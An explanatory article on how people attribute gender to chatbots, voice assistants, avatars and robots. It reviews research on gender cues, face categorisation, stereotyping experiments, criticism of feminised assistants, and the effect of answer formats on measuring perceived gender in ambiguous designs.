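# Gender stereotyping of gender-ambiguous avatars and robots

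## What it means for a machine to have a perceived gender

Chatbots, voice assistants, on-screen avatars and robots have no sex or gender identity, but people still call them "he" or "she", give them men's or women's names, and sometimes expect different things of them as a result. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use and respond to machines, have examined this habit since the 1990s, mostly by comparing machines that look or sound male with ones that look or sound female. More recently, some have looked at what happens when designers try to give a machine no clear gender.

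*Who is ready for a gender-ambiguous chatbot?* (2024) describes an experiment in which people asked a chatbot for a bank's opening hours, a task that has very little to do with gender, and then reported which gender they had perceived in the chatbot. Designers can deliberately give a chatbot an androgynous face, but their intention does not determine which gender customers perceive. One customer might see a woman with short hair, another might see a young man, and a third might barely look at the picture.

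*Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022), a review of experiments with humanoid robots, distinguishes gender encoding from gender decoding. Encoding is when a designer gives a machine features that mark it as male or female, and decoding is when a user assigns a gender to the machine. Encoding is optional, since a designer can build a robot with few human features, or at least not add long hair to a body that already looks like a woman's. Decoding seems to be spontaneous, and it happens even when nobody encoded a gender. For example, people attribute gender to the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner.

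Gender cues are the features people use to judge a machine's gender. *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds et al., 2026) lists many, including facial features, body shape, clothing, make-up, vocal pitch, movement, name, pronouns and occupation. A machine's perceived gender is the gender a person reports after taking in such cues, so it depends on the person as well as the machine. The paper gives the example of Pepper, a humanoid robot that may be seen as a boy in Japan and a woman in the West, partly because its sellers marketed it differently in different countries.

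Some vocabulary from psychology is needed as well. Anthropomorphism means either human-likeness in a machine's design or the tendency to see human qualities in it, and both make it easier to see a gender. Social categorisation is the act of placing someone or something in a group such as men or women, which people often do within a fraction of a second. A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like. Gender stereotypes tend to follow two groups of traits: agency, meaning assertive and capable, which people associate with men, and communion, meaning caring and warm, which they associate with women. (Agency in this sense has nothing to do with whether software is an "agent".)

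In an experiment summarised by Widder (2022) in *Gender and Robots*, two researchers gendered a robot with simple props, such as longer hair for the female version and a hat for the male one. Participants rated the male version higher on agency and the female version higher on communion. They also thought the male version was better suited to mathematical tasks and the female version to verbal tasks.

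### Neutral, ambiguous and non-binary designs

A designer who wants neither a male nor a female machine may be after quite different things, and the literature often runs them together.

A gender-neutral machine carries few or no gender cues. The usual example is an abstract icon, such as the two blue rings that represented Microsoft's assistant Cortana. This neutrality can be partial, since Microsoft also gave Cortana a woman's voice and the name of a female video-game character.

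A gender-ambiguous machine has many gender cues, and they conflict. The bank chatbot's androgynous face is one example. Q, a voice promoted as "genderless", is probably another, because any voice that sounds human has a pitch, and listeners use pitch to tell men from women. Research cited in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, a paper on how people gender conversational assistants, found that listeners assign binary genders to ambiguous voices.

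The makers of a non-binary machine present it as a character who is neither a man nor a woman, and they succeed if users recognise that identity. A user who cannot decide on the machine's gender has not recognised it as non-binary. One study in Seaborn and colleagues' review used names to present gender, calling its versions Samantha, Samuel and, for the non-binary one, Sam.

Questionnaires can hide these differences. On a single scale from masculine to feminine, a blank icon and a face with both a beard and lipstick both score in the middle. On separate scales for masculinity and femininity, the icon scores low on both and the face scores high on both. Five of the 51 papers in the review, which covers 2014 to 2024, treated masculinity and femininity as opposite ends of one scale. The first paper to offer a response category beyond male and female dates from 2018.

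In *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) call some of their computer-generated human faces "gender-neutral" because earlier tests had validated them as such. But a human face can hardly be free of gender cues the way an icon can, so these faces are closer to ambiguous than to neutral.

### Do people apply social rules to computers?

Adults know that a computer is neither a man nor a woman, but *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argues that their dealings with computers, television and new media are fundamentally social, just like their dealings with other people. It says that this applies to everyone, happens often, and does not go away when people think about it. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) later described the process as "mindless", meaning that people apply social categories, including gender, to a machine without believing that the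 categories fit.

The best-known test for gender is an experiment by Nass, Moon and Green (1997) with 40 participants, in which voice was the only suggestion of gender. A computer with a recorded male or female voice tutored participants on computers and technology, a stereotypically male topic, and on love and relationships, a stereotypically female one. A second computer with a different recorded voice then praised the tutor's performance, and participants gave their opinion of both machines.

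Participants showed gender stereotyping in all three ways the researchers tested. They found praise from a male-voiced evaluator more convincing than praise from a female-voiced one. They also found the tutor more informative on love and relationships when it had a female voice, and more informative on technology when it had a male one. In the debriefing, every participant said that the voices had made no difference and that it would be ludicrous to stereotype a computer. The experimenters had not deceived anyone about where the voices came from, so a belief that a man or a woman was speaking from the next room cannot explain the result.

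These were recordings of real people, so participants may have judged the speaker behind the recording. A later experiment partly addressed this problem by using plainly synthetic speech. Participants took advice from a "male" voice pitched at 115 hertz more often than from a "female" voice at 220 hertz.

A larger worry is that the 1997 finding may no longer hold. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), Jones and Zellou ran a version of the tutoring session with 85 American undergraduates and four of Amazon's commercial synthetic voices. Each student heard ten facts on one of the old topics in a male voice and ten on the other in a female voice, took a recognition test after each, and rated the tutor from 0 to 100 on competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability. Voice gender had no significant effect on any of these measures. Competence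 ratings leaned slightly in the stereotyped direction, with the female voice doing relatively better on love and relationships, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = .11).

An insensitive questionnaire is unlikely to explain that result, because the same students rated Spanish-accented voices as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful than native ones. However, the design had no second computer giving praise, so it tested only the stereotype about topics, and 61 of the 85 students were women. Together, the two experiments are consistent with the modest claim that a voice alone can lead people to apply gender stereotypes to a machine, but not with the strong claim that it does so for everyone.

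### The criticism of feminised assistants

Technology companies have put female voices into millions of homes. Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant all launched with only a female voice, and by 2019 Alexa and Cortana still had no full male alternative. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) write in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* that around 70 percent of voice assistants offered only a female voice. Companies usually defended this choice by citing customer preference. Amazon, for example, said it had tested male and female voices for Alexa and that customers preferred the female one.

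In May 2019, UNESCO attacked this practice in *I'd Blush if I Could*, published with the EQUALS coalition, which works on gender gaps in digital skills. The title was Siri's stock response to a sexist insult. Apple had by then replaced the line with the flatter "I don't know how to respond to that", which EQUALS still counted as submissive.

UNESCO's main complaint was that voice assistants pair a woman's voice with a servant's job. An assistant carries out orders whatever the user's tone, so if it always sounds like a woman, it may teach people that women are "subservient and tolerant of poor treatment", a phrase from the UNESCO report quoted in The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias*. A related complaint was that companies had scripted coy or even grateful replies to harassment. UNESCO also worried that when a clumsy program with a woman's voice makes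 a mistake, users may perceive it as a woman's mistake.

UNESCO did not accept customer preference as a defence for giving voice assistants female voices. It cited research in which people preferred a female voice for help and a male voice for authoritative statements. If that is right, the preference is partly a stereotype, and companies that follow it pass the stereotype on. A universal preference for female voices would also not explain why Apple's Siri defaulted to a male voice in Arabic, French, Dutch and British English.

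The argument is weakest where it moves from female assistants to the treatment of women. UNESCO relied on a psychologist's argument that people's associations depend on how often they meet two things together, so more female assistants would strengthen the link between "woman" and "assistant". This is a plausible inference from how people learn associations in general, but it does not measure how smart speaker owners later treat the women they know.

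Among other remedies, UNESCO urged companies to offer gender-neutral versions of their assistants. The hope is that removing the woman's voice will also remove the stereotype. Whether this works depends on how users perceive the replacement.

### Four links from cue to behaviour

Both the criticism and the remedy assume a sequence of events in the user's mind, which can be written out as four links:

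1. The user notices a gender cue, such as a jawline, a pitch or a name.
2. The user assigns a gender to the machine.
3. A stereotype about that gender comes to mind. Psychologists call this stereotype activation.
4. The stereotype changes a judgement or an act, such as a rating, a payment or a decision to follow advice. This is stereotype application.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Female-voiced assistants carry a very strong gender cue, but Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research showing that some users regard them as neutral or as something different altogether, so the second link fails even though the first holds. The opposite happens with the Roomba, which people give a gender although it has hardly any gender cues.

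Reina and colleagues showed masculine, feminine and "neutral" faces to 359 people and found that the gender of the face alone made no significant difference to how agentic or communal they judged it to be. Earlier tests had confirmed that the faces looked as intended, so the most likely explanation is that people perceived the gender but did not apply the stereotype. Even when people do stereotype a robot, they may not like or accept it any more or less. In Perugia and Lisy's review, a robot's gender had its strongest effects on stereotyping and little effect on liking and acceptance.

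A difference in behaviour does not prove that people perceived a machine's gender and applied a stereotype to it. If people follow a low voice more readily than a high one, they may associate men with authority, or the low voice may have been easier to hear over a laptop speaker. To find out, experimenters have to measure the steps in between. The simplest measurement is the manipulation check, which asks participants what gender they saw. Many researchers skip it. Seaborn and colleagues examined 191 papers in full and had to exclude 54 because the experimenters had manipulated a machine's gender without measuring how people perceived it. When such a study finds no effect, nobody can tell whether participants resisted the stereotype or never perceived the machine as male or female. Widder recommends running the check even on robots that nobody tried to gender.

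## How people sort a face into male or female

Most of the evidence on the first two links, from gender cue to perceived gender, comes from experiments with human faces. Participants usually see a face and answer "male" or "female", and they are very accurate even when some cues are missing. In *What's the difference between men and women?* (Burton, Bruce and Dench, 1993), people saw photographs of adults who had hidden their hair under a swimming cap, and 96 percent of the answers were still correct. This makes it hard to design a face with no clear gender, because removing the most obvious cue leaves many others.

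### Which features carry the information

Burton and colleagues tried to find a formula that could sort faces into male and female as their participants had. They measured the faces of 91 men and 88 women from the front and in profile, recording distances between key points, ratios and angles. They looked for the weighted combination of measurements that best separated the men from the women. Twelve distances from the front view classified 85 percent of the faces correctly, and so did six three-dimensional distances calculated from both views. The formula needed a mixture of 16 measurements to reach 94 percent, which is close to human accuracy. Even then, its performance correlated far from perfectly with people's, so people probably use information that the measurements left out.

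Some of the information people use to tell male faces from female ones is probably on the surface of the face. Bruce, Burton and colleagues (1993), in *Sex discrimination*, found that people judged sex considerably less accurately from three-dimensional models, which keep a face's shape but lose its surface detail, than from photographs. Russell (2009) proposed one such surface cue, the contrast between the eyes and lips and the skin around them. On this hypothesis, women's faces have more contrast than men's, and people see high-contrast faces as more feminine without knowing why. Make-up usually darkens the eyes and lips, which would exaggerate the difference.

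Brown and Perrett (1993), in *What gives a face its gender?*, tested which parts of a face most help people judge its gender. They averaged 16 men's faces into a male prototype and 16 women's faces into a female prototype. They masked the hair, hairline, ears and neck, and showed people the remaining features one at a time or in neighbouring pairs. The brows and eyes together were the most informative, followed by the brows alone, the eyes alone, the whole jaw, the chin, the nose and mouth together, and the mouth alone. People could not tell gender from the nose alone.

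Brown and Perrett then grafted features from one prototype into the other, and the order changed. Swapping the jaw now had the largest effect on perceived gender, followed by the brows and eyes together, the chin, and the brows alone. They attribute the difference to how the features fit together, since a new jaw changes the proportions of the whole face. The exact ranking comes from a single pair of averaged faces, so it may not hold for others. The swapping experiment is closer to what an avatar designer does, and it suggests that a designer can't predict the effect of a masculine jaw from how masculine it looks in isolation.

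Some cues also change from moment to moment. The distance between the eyelid and the eyebrow is smaller in men than in women. *More about brows*, a 1999 paper on pose and perceived gender, points out that this distance also shrinks when people lower their brows, or lower their head and look up at the camera. An animated avatar can therefore gain or lose a gender cue by frowning.

### Hair

The swimming-cap result shows that people can tell male from female faces without seeing hair. When hair is visible, however, it has a strong and very early effect. Psychologists have studied this effect with priming experiments, in which participants see a face and then respond to something else, such as a word. If seeing a man's face makes people respond faster to words connected with men, the face has brought the category "male" to mind, although nobody asked about it. The same method can detect stereotype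 activation, for example by using words for stereotypically male or female traits.

In *A boy primed Sue*, Macrae and Martin (2007) found in three priming experiments that hair alone was enough to activate both a sex category and its stereotypes. They used short- and long-haired faces of both sexes. After a long exposure to a face, the priming matched the person's sex, but after a short one, hair could mislead people, so that women's faces primed knowledge about men.

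People sometimes reverse their first judgment of whether a face is male or female. Freeman (2013), in *Abrupt category shifts during real-time person perception*, explains this by distinguishing how noticeable a feature is from how informative it is. Hair is easy to see but only moderately reliable, since many women have short hair and many men have long hair. The inner features of the face are more reliable but take longer to process. A first impression can therefore rest mostly on hair and change once people have processed the inner features.

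### How "male" and "female" compete

An older view held that a face switches on one category, which then switches on its stereotypes. Freeman and Ambady (2011), in *A Dynamic Interactive Theory of Person Construal*, instead propose that both categories become partly active at once and compete as evidence arrives. They built a computer model of this process as a network of nodes, each standing for a small hypothesis about the person. The nodes sit on four levels:

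- **Cues**, such as male or female facial features and vocal features.
- **Categories**, such as male and female.
- **Stereotypes**, such as aggressive and docile.
- **Higher-order states**, such as a goal or the instructions for a task.

Each node represents a hypothesis, such as that the face is male, and the node's activation is the current strength of that hypothesis. Male cues excite the "male" node and inhibit the "female" node, and the two category nodes inhibit each other. Most connections run in both directions. For example, the "male" node excites the "aggressive" node, which also excites "male", so a stereotype can influence the categorisation that activated it.

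The network works in small steps. At each step, a node adds up the activation of the nodes connected to it, multiplied by the strength of each connection, along with any outside input and a little random noise. If this net input is positive, the node's activation a changes by

0.4 × (1 − a) × net input − 0.1 × a

The first term pushes the node's activation towards its maximum of 1, and the second pulls it back towards its resting value of 0. For example, a node that starts at 0 with a constant net input of 0.5 would rise to 0.20 after one step and 0.34 after two, and level off at about 0.67. In the real network, the input keeps changing because every other node is changing too. When the net input is negative, (a + 0.2) replaces (1 − a), and the activation falls towards a minimum of −0.2.

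Freeman and Ambady gave the model two male faces, running each simulation 100 times for 150 steps. The first was a typical face, with inputs of .95 for male cues and .05 for female cues. On average, the activation of "male" settled at .52 and that of "female" at −.03. The second was a feminine-looking man's face, with inputs of .55 and .45. Both activations rose at first, but the categories then inhibited each other until "male" settled at .48 and "female" fell back to .02. The model therefore categorized the second face as male almost as firmly as the first, with a gap of .46 between the final activations compared with .55, even though the gap between the inputs was only .10 compared with .90.

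If people's minds work like this, their perception of a gender-ambiguous design is unstable. The two categories do not both stay half active for long, and when the cues are nearly balanced, random noise can decide which one wins. The same person could then see the same avatar as a man one day and a woman the next. However, Freeman and Ambady set the model's connection strengths and inputs by intuition, and they describe their simulations as "existence proofs". The model shows that competition can turn mixed cues into a clear answer, but its numbers are not measurements of anyone's perception.

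The two-way connections also imply that expectations should matter most when a face is ambiguous. Weißflog and Grigoryan (2023) found this pattern when they showed participants faces along with information about each person's occupation and behaviour. Participants relied mainly on the face when it looked clearly male or female, but the extra information significantly changed their answers when the face was ambiguous.

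### Mouse-tracking

We cannot tell from a final answer of "male" whether the person also considered "female". Freeman, Ambady and colleagues (2008), in *Will a Category Cue Attract You?*, looked for signs of the rejected category in people's hand movements. A face appeared at the bottom of a computer screen, and participants moved the mouse to click "male" in one top corner or "female" in the other. Software recorded the cursor's position about 70 times a second.

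In the first experiment, 23 students used a cursor to categorise 40 photographs of men and women, half of whom had hair of a length typical for their sex. The cursor bent further towards the wrong answer on its way to the correct one when the hair was atypical. The researchers measured the area between each path and a straight line, using a grid on which the screen was 2 units wide and 1.5 high. The average area was 0.56 for short-haired men and 0.67 for long-haired men. For women, it was 0.55 with long hair and 0.66 with short hair.

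A second experiment with 25 students used faces without hair. The researchers generated average-looking male and female faces by computer, then moved each one about 25 percent of the way towards the average of the other sex. This change increased the area from 0.54 to 0.70 for male faces and from 0.53 to 0.69 for female ones. Across both experiments, participants made only 25 errors in roughly 1,900 trials, 23 of them on atypical faces.

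The average path could look smoothly curved even if no individual path did, because people might go straight to the right answer on some trials and, on others, go to the wrong corner and then turn back sharply. Freeman and colleagues therefore checked whether the paths fell into two separate groups, and found no sign that they did. Most paths for atypical faces were moderately curved, as expected if both categories were partially activated.

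In the first experiment of Freeman's 2013 paper, 32 students categorised computer-generated faces at eight steps from very male to very female. On some trials they moved the cursor towards one answer and then abruptly switched to the other, and they did this more often when the face was more ambiguous. When Freeman excluded those trials, the remaining cursor paths still curved more for more ambiguous faces. An androgynous face can therefore prolong competition between the two categories, but it can also produce a nearly complete first impression that the viewer then reverses.

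The meaning of a cue also depends on the faces people have just seen. In Freeman's second experiment, one group of students saw mostly short-haired men and long-haired women, while another saw mostly long-haired men and short-haired women. Atypical faces caused more reversals in the first group, but typical faces caused more in the second. A session of only 100 faces weakened or even flipped an association that the students had presumably learned over a lifetime. The smooth bending did not fully reverse, though. In trials without an abrupt turn, typical faces produced about the same curvature in both groups.

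Mouse paths might also curve because people who are unsure move up the middle of the screen until they decide. With only two answers available, seeing a face as partly female would look much the same as not being certain it's male. Mouse-tracking is good evidence that mixed cues make categorisation slower and less direct, but weaker evidence about what happens in the viewer's mind as they decide.

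### The categorisation curve

When researchers show many faces between clearly male and clearly female, the share of "female" answers does not rise in a straight line. It stays low for masculine faces, climbs steeply around the middle and then levels off. *Assessing implicit attitudes about androgyny* describes earlier research with this kind of result, in which the faces changed steadily but people's judgements did not. A common way to write such a curve is

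P(female) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − c)))

Here P(female) is the share of "female" answers, and x is the face's femininity, from −1 (very masculine) through 0 (an even mixture) to 1 (very feminine). The parameter k sets how steep the curve is, and c is the balance point, the femininity at which a face gets equal numbers of "male" and "female" answers.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. An evenly mixed face has x = 0. If k = 6 and c = 0, the exponent is 0, and the share of "female" answers is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent. If the balance point moves to c = 0.2, the exponent becomes −6 × (0 − 0.2) = 1.2. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32, the share falls to 1/4.32, or about 23 percent.

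| Femininity of the face (x) | "Female" answers if c = 0 | "Female" answers if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 86% |

A small bias thus has its largest effect on the faces that designers intend to be ambiguous. The same bias would have less effect with a flatter curve. If k were 2, the evenly mixed face would still get about 40 percent "female" answers. *Converging Evidence of Ubiquitous Male Bias in Human Sex Perception* (2016) suggests that the balance point for human faces lies slightly on the feminine side, which would make c a little greater than 0.

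Because the curve doesn't measure confidence, a score of 50 percent can mean that every participant was guessing, or that half were certain the avatar was a man and half were certain it was a woman. In the second case, the design looks balanced on average, but no participant found it ambiguous. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by asking participants how confident they are or by showing each person the same face several times.

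Androgyny is also probably not just the midpoint of one scale. In a master's thesis, Greenberg (2022) compared morphed blends of a man's and a woman's face with the faces of naturally androgynous people. Participants rated the two sets as equally androgynous but the natural faces as significantly more feminine. A designer who blends male and female faces in equal parts may therefore get a face that looks different from an androgynous person's.

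### Does it happen automatically, and does a stereotype follow?

People quickly notice what group a face belongs to. Cloutier, Mason and Macrae (2005), in *The perceptual determinants of person construal*, found that participants extracted categories more efficiently than identities, including when faces were blurred, upside-down or shown very briefly. But all tasks in which participants press "male" or "female" are limited as evidence of automatic categorisation, because the experimenter has told participants to categorise.

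Other experiments avoid this by giving participants something else to do. Mason, Cloutier and Macrae (2006), in *On construing others*, had people judge words in the centre of the screen while trying to ignore faces on either side. The faces still brought sex categories to mind in one experiment and gender stereotypes in another. The number of faces affected the category responses but not the stereotype responses.

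Martin, Swainson and colleagues, in *The Simultaneous Extraction of Multiple Social Categories from Unfamiliar Faces*, asked students whether each face in a series was under or over thirty. Sex was irrelevant to the task, but when two faces in a row called for the same answer about age, students responded faster if the second face was also the same sex as the first. They must have registered the sex of the faces while judging age.

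In *A face with a cue* (2007), Martin and Macrae found priming even from blurred faces, as long as the hairstyle was visible. When they removed the hair, the priming disappeared, but participants asked whether the face was male or female could still tell about as well as before. Evidently, people can tell a person's sex when asked even if it doesn't come to mind unprompted.

Martin and Macrae's result matters for the manipulation check, because a person who never thought about the gender of a hairless robot head may still give an answer when asked on a questionnaire. The check measures whether people can see gender when they look for it, so it may overstate how much they noticed while using the machine. Asking after the task and offering an option such as "I didn't think about it" would reduce the problem.

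Stereotypes depend even more on circumstances. Lemm (2005) describes an experiment by Blair and Banaji in which participants tried to counter a gender stereotype. They could not eliminate the priming effect when the second stimulus started 350 milliseconds after the first, but they did so easily when it started 2,000 milliseconds after. Freeman (2024), in *Social categorization*, also describes stereotype activation as conditional and notes that attention and motivation can reduce its effects.

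Mixed cues may bring two sets of stereotypes to mind. In *Motions of the hand expose the partial and parallel activation of stereotypes* (2009), Freeman and Ambady had participants choose which of two adjectives, such as "aggressive" and "docile", was stereotypically appropriate for a face. When the face was a slightly feminine man's, the cursor bent towards the feminine adjective before people clicked the masculine one. This suggests that both stereotypes were partly active, but because participants were told to pick the stereotypical adjective, it does not show that people would have used a stereotype unprompted. Someone rating an avatar on a questionnaire has several seconds to think, and a stereotype that came to mind early may no longer affect the rating. This may be one reason Reina and colleagues found no stereotyping based on face gender alone.

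### Observers who use more than two categories

The competition model and most of the experiments have only two sex categories. Atwood, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *Flexibility in Continuous Judgments of Gender/Sex and Race*, tested how far people's judgements depend on that restriction. Across six preregistered studies, 1,292 participants placed each face along a line from male to female instead of choosing a label.

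Cisgender participants, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth, put typical faces in two clusters. They agreed less about intermediate faces and placed them less accurately. In one study, transgender and non-binary participants made smaller errors with intermediate faces than cisgender heterosexual participants. An androgynous avatar may therefore look more clearly androgynous to some users than to others, and anyone who tests it only with cisgender participants could miss this difference.

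Atwood and colleagues also found that cisgender participants placed intermediate faces on the line more accurately when it had a third category than when it had only male and female. Marking the midpoint did not help as much, so the benefit seems to come from having a category to put the face in. Participants needed very little training to use the third category. But the task asked them to attend closely to gender, so it doesn't show that they would spontaneously see a third category in ordinary life.

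Differences in how groups of observers categorise gender may depend more on their attitudes and social contact than on their identity. *Gender categorization and memory in transgender and cisgender people*, a registered report with 1,144 participants, found that people encoded gender automatically. Openness to non-binary identities and contact with transgender people largely accounted for the group differences in categorisation. This statistical association does not show whether more contact would change how a person sees a face.

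Even when people have other options, they mostly choose male or female. In Weißflog and Grigoryan's studies, participants chose non-binary for 10 to 13 percent of the people they saw, and were more likely to do so when the face was ambiguous. *Toward Inclusive Research* describes an experiment with 105 participants in which about half sometimes chose answers such as "non-binary" and "I don't know". Free-text boxes did not have a similar effect, and "woman" and "man" remained the most common answers throughout.

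## What people see in a gender-ambiguous avatar

The bank chatbot experiment tested what people see in an ambiguous avatar while they are also trying to get something done, as they ordinarily would be when using a chatbot. In most face experiments, participants have little to do except look at faces.

### The bank chatbot

*Rethinking feminized service bots* (Aumüller et al., 2024) describes an online experiment in which 1,064 people tried a working prototype of a bank's customer service chatbot. Some participants saw a human face that was meant to be gender-ambiguous, and the others saw an abstract icon. After the chat, they reported which gender they had perceived and how much they would like to use the chatbot. They also picked their ideal look for it from a set of abstract icons and male, female and gender-ambiguous human avatars.

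Most participants called the ambiguous face male or female, although its designers had avoided giving it a clear gender. Fewer than a quarter recognised it as ambiguous.

Careless answers are an unlikely explanation, because people label avatars very consistently when the gender cues agree. In *VALID* (2023), participants of several races identified the race and gender of each avatar in a library of 42. Whatever their own race, they perceived every avatar as its intended gender, although they disagreed about the race of some. Labelling was their only task, though, so they probably looked at the avatars more closely than people look at a chatbot's avatar when asking about opening hours.

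The choice between the face and the icon made no significant difference to how much people wanted to use the chatbot. If the two groups were about equal in size, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. But no group used a chatbot with a clearly female avatar, which is the design that critics want companies to replace. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a bank would lose users by replacing a female avatar with an ambiguous one.

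When participants could choose any design, most chose an abstract icon. *Who is ready for a gender-ambiguous chatbot?* reports that men had a significantly stronger preference for a female-looking chatbot than women did, and women were more open to ambiguous designs.

These preferences may matter little in practice, since people can have a favourite avatar without caring enough about it to use the chatbot more. *Chatbots in Banking* (2025), a later paper from the same university in Linz, analysed two studies with a total of 1,931 participants. Relevance, enjoyment and usefulness best predicted whether people intended to use a banking chatbot, while the user's own gender did not help predict it. The analysis did not repeat the comparison between the ambiguous face and the icon, so it does not show whether other samples would also fail to recognise the face as ambiguous.

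### Did seeing a woman make people keener?

Participants who perceived the chatbot as a woman were more eager to use it. This correlation doesn't show that a female appearance attracts users, because the researchers controlled which picture each participant saw but not which gender the participant perceived. People who saw a woman may have differed from the others before the chat began.

An example shows how this could produce the result. Suppose 200 people see the same ambiguous face. Half of them like chatbots and rate their intention to use this one at 6 out of 7, while the other half rate it at 3. Suppose also that the people who like chatbots have used more assistants with female voices and names, so they more often expect a chatbot to be female. Of the 100 who like chatbots, 60 see the face as a woman's, compared with 40 of the other 100.

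The average intention among the 100 people who saw a woman is then

(60 × 6 + 40 × 3) / 100 = 4.8

and among the 100 who did not, it is

(40 × 6 + 60 × 3) / 100 = 4.2

The people who saw a woman are keener by 0.6 points, although in this example perceived gender has no effect on anyone's intention.

A pleasant chat could also make people more likely to remember the chatbot as a woman, since they associate women with warmth. Or people may see the gender they prefer. *Who is ready for a gender-ambiguous chatbot?* reports that participants had a significantly higher intention to use the chatbot when its perceived gender matched the gender they preferred. A man who would like a female assistant might be more likely to see an ambiguous face as female, and he might also have been keener on the chatbot from the start. The preference itself is hard to interpret because participants stated it after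 the chat, which could have changed it.

To test whether perceived gender itself matters, researchers would have to vary it independently of who the participants are. They could randomly assign participants to clearly male, clearly female or ambiguous avatars. They could also keep the ambiguous face and randomly give it a man's or a woman's name to influence which gender people see, although names have associations besides gender.

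### How the answer options shape the result

"Fewer than a quarter" is a count of people who gave a particular answer, and that number depends on which answers the questionnaire offers. Most studies of avatars use one of four formats:

- a forced choice between "male" and "female"
- a single scale from masculine to feminine
- separate scales for masculinity and femininity
- a list of labels that includes something like "ambiguous", "neither" or "I don't know"

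The same perceptions can produce very different results in a forced choice, on a single scale, and on separate scales. Suppose 100 people look at an avatar. Forty see a man, 24 see a woman, 20 see a mixture of masculine and feminine features, and 16 form no impression of its gender. In a forced choice between man and woman, the last two groups have to guess, and we can assume they split evenly. On a single scale from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine), the people who see a man answer 20, those who see a woman answer 80, and everyone else answers 50. On separate scales for masculinity and femininity, each from 0 to 100, people who see a man or a woman give 80 to that gender and 20 to the other. Those who see a mixture give 60 to both, and those with no impression give 20 to both.

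| Answer format | Result | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Male" or "female" | 58 male, 42 female | Most people see a man |
| One scale from masculine to feminine | Average of 45 | The avatar is close to neutral |
| Separate scales | Masculinity 52, femininity 42 | The avatar is moderately masculine and feminine |
| Labels including "ambiguous" and "don't know" | 40 male, 24 female, 20 ambiguous, 16 don't know | Few people find the avatar ambiguous |

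All four results describe the same 100 people. A company advertising its avatar as neutral could report the second, and a critic could report the first or the last.

Another weakness of single scales is that an avatar can pass a manipulation check without being ambiguous. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), participants rated three voices from 1 (feminine) through 3 (ambiguous) to 5 (masculine). The feminine voice averaged 1.14, the ambiguous voice 3.93 and the masculine voice 4.89. All three differed significantly, so the manipulation worked in that people could tell the voices apart. But the "ambiguous" voice was rated about halfway between the ambiguous point and the masculine voice, so the study compared reactions to a feminine voice, a somewhat masculine one and a very masculine one. Participants also found the ambiguous voice more robotic than the other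 two, which could affect their reactions whatever gender they heard.

*Feminity, masculinity and androgyny*, an early study with separate scales, asked 48 people to rate seven virtual humans on femininity, masculinity and gender ambiguity. The aim was to find strongly feminine, masculine and androgynous characters for a system that would answer medical questions. The participant's own gender, combined with the order in which the characters appeared, strongly affected all three ratings. This fits Freeman's finding that the meaning of a cue depends on the faces people have just seen. A character that seems androgynous after two very feminine ones might seem feminine after two masculine ones, so a rating from one set of characters may not hold when the character appears alone in an app.

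Some researchers ask people to compare designs directly. In *Designing Robot Identity* (2024), online participants first rated pictures of a robot in masculine clothing, feminine clothing or no clothing. They then saw all three versions together, picked the most masculine and the most feminine, and explained their choices. Designers can learn from the explanations which cues people noticed, but the choices are weak evidence of how strongly gendered each version looks, because participants pick one as the most feminine even if they think none of them looks feminine.

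Labels such as "ambiguous" and "I don't know" let people avoid "male" and "female", but they aren't interchangeable, because "I don't know" describes the person answering rather than the avatar. Someone who is sure that a face mixes masculine and feminine features might reject "I don't know", and someone who hardly looked might choose it for a face that is plainly male. In *Can gender categorization influence the perception of animated virtual humans?* (2022), participants who judged an animated baby could answer "I don't know". That option makes sense for a baby, whose face and body have few gender cues, but it would be harder to interpret for an adult face with a strong jaw and long eyelashes.

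Listing "gender-ambiguous" as an option can also suggest an answer. People who see it learn that the researchers think some avatars are ambiguous, and a few may choose it for that reason. If so, the share who notice the ambiguity without a prompt would be even lower than the share who tick the box. An open question, such as "How would you describe this character?", avoids the hint, but people who noticed the ambiguity may not think to mention it.

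### Faces that are neutral only on average

An average rating can hide disagreement in the same way as a 50 percent share of "female" answers. Suppose 100 people rate a face from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine) and all of them answer 50. The average is 50, and everyone finds the face balanced. Now suppose that 50 people answer 20 and the other 50 answer 80. The average is

(50 × 20 + 50 × 80) / 100 = 50

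This is the same average, but nobody finds the face balanced.

An average rating can fall at the midpoint because half the people see a man and half see a woman. Testing whether the average differs from the midpoint would not reveal this split, and recruiting more people would only make the average more precise. Separate scales for masculinity and femininity do not reveal it either if researchers average each scale on its own. Suppose the half who see a man rate the face 80 for masculinity and 20 for femininity, and the other half do the reverse. Both averages are then 50, and the face appears equally masculine and feminine.

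The disagreement shows up in the spread of the answers. The standard deviation is 0 when everyone answers 50, and 30 when half the group answers 20 and half answers 80. The share of people who answer between 40 and 60 is 100 percent in the first case and 0 percent in the second. With separate scales, researchers can calculate the gap between each person's two ratings and then average the gaps. In the split group, each person's gap is 60 points, so the average gap is also 60, even though both scales have the same average rating.

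Mooshammer and Etzrodt found that listeners rated a gender-ambiguous voice as ambiguous on average, but the ratings covered a very wide range of the scale, which suggests that many listeners leaned towards one gender. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many of the individual listeners perceived the voice.

The same problem affects anything else researchers measure, including liking, trust and abuse. Suppose people give the female version of an avatar an average liking score of 5 and the male version a score of 4. If 60 percent of people see the ambiguous version as a woman, the rest see it as a man, and everyone reacts accordingly, its average will be

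0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6

In this example, the ambiguous avatar scores between the other two even though nobody reacted to its ambiguity, so the middle score doesn't show that ambiguity softened people's reactions.

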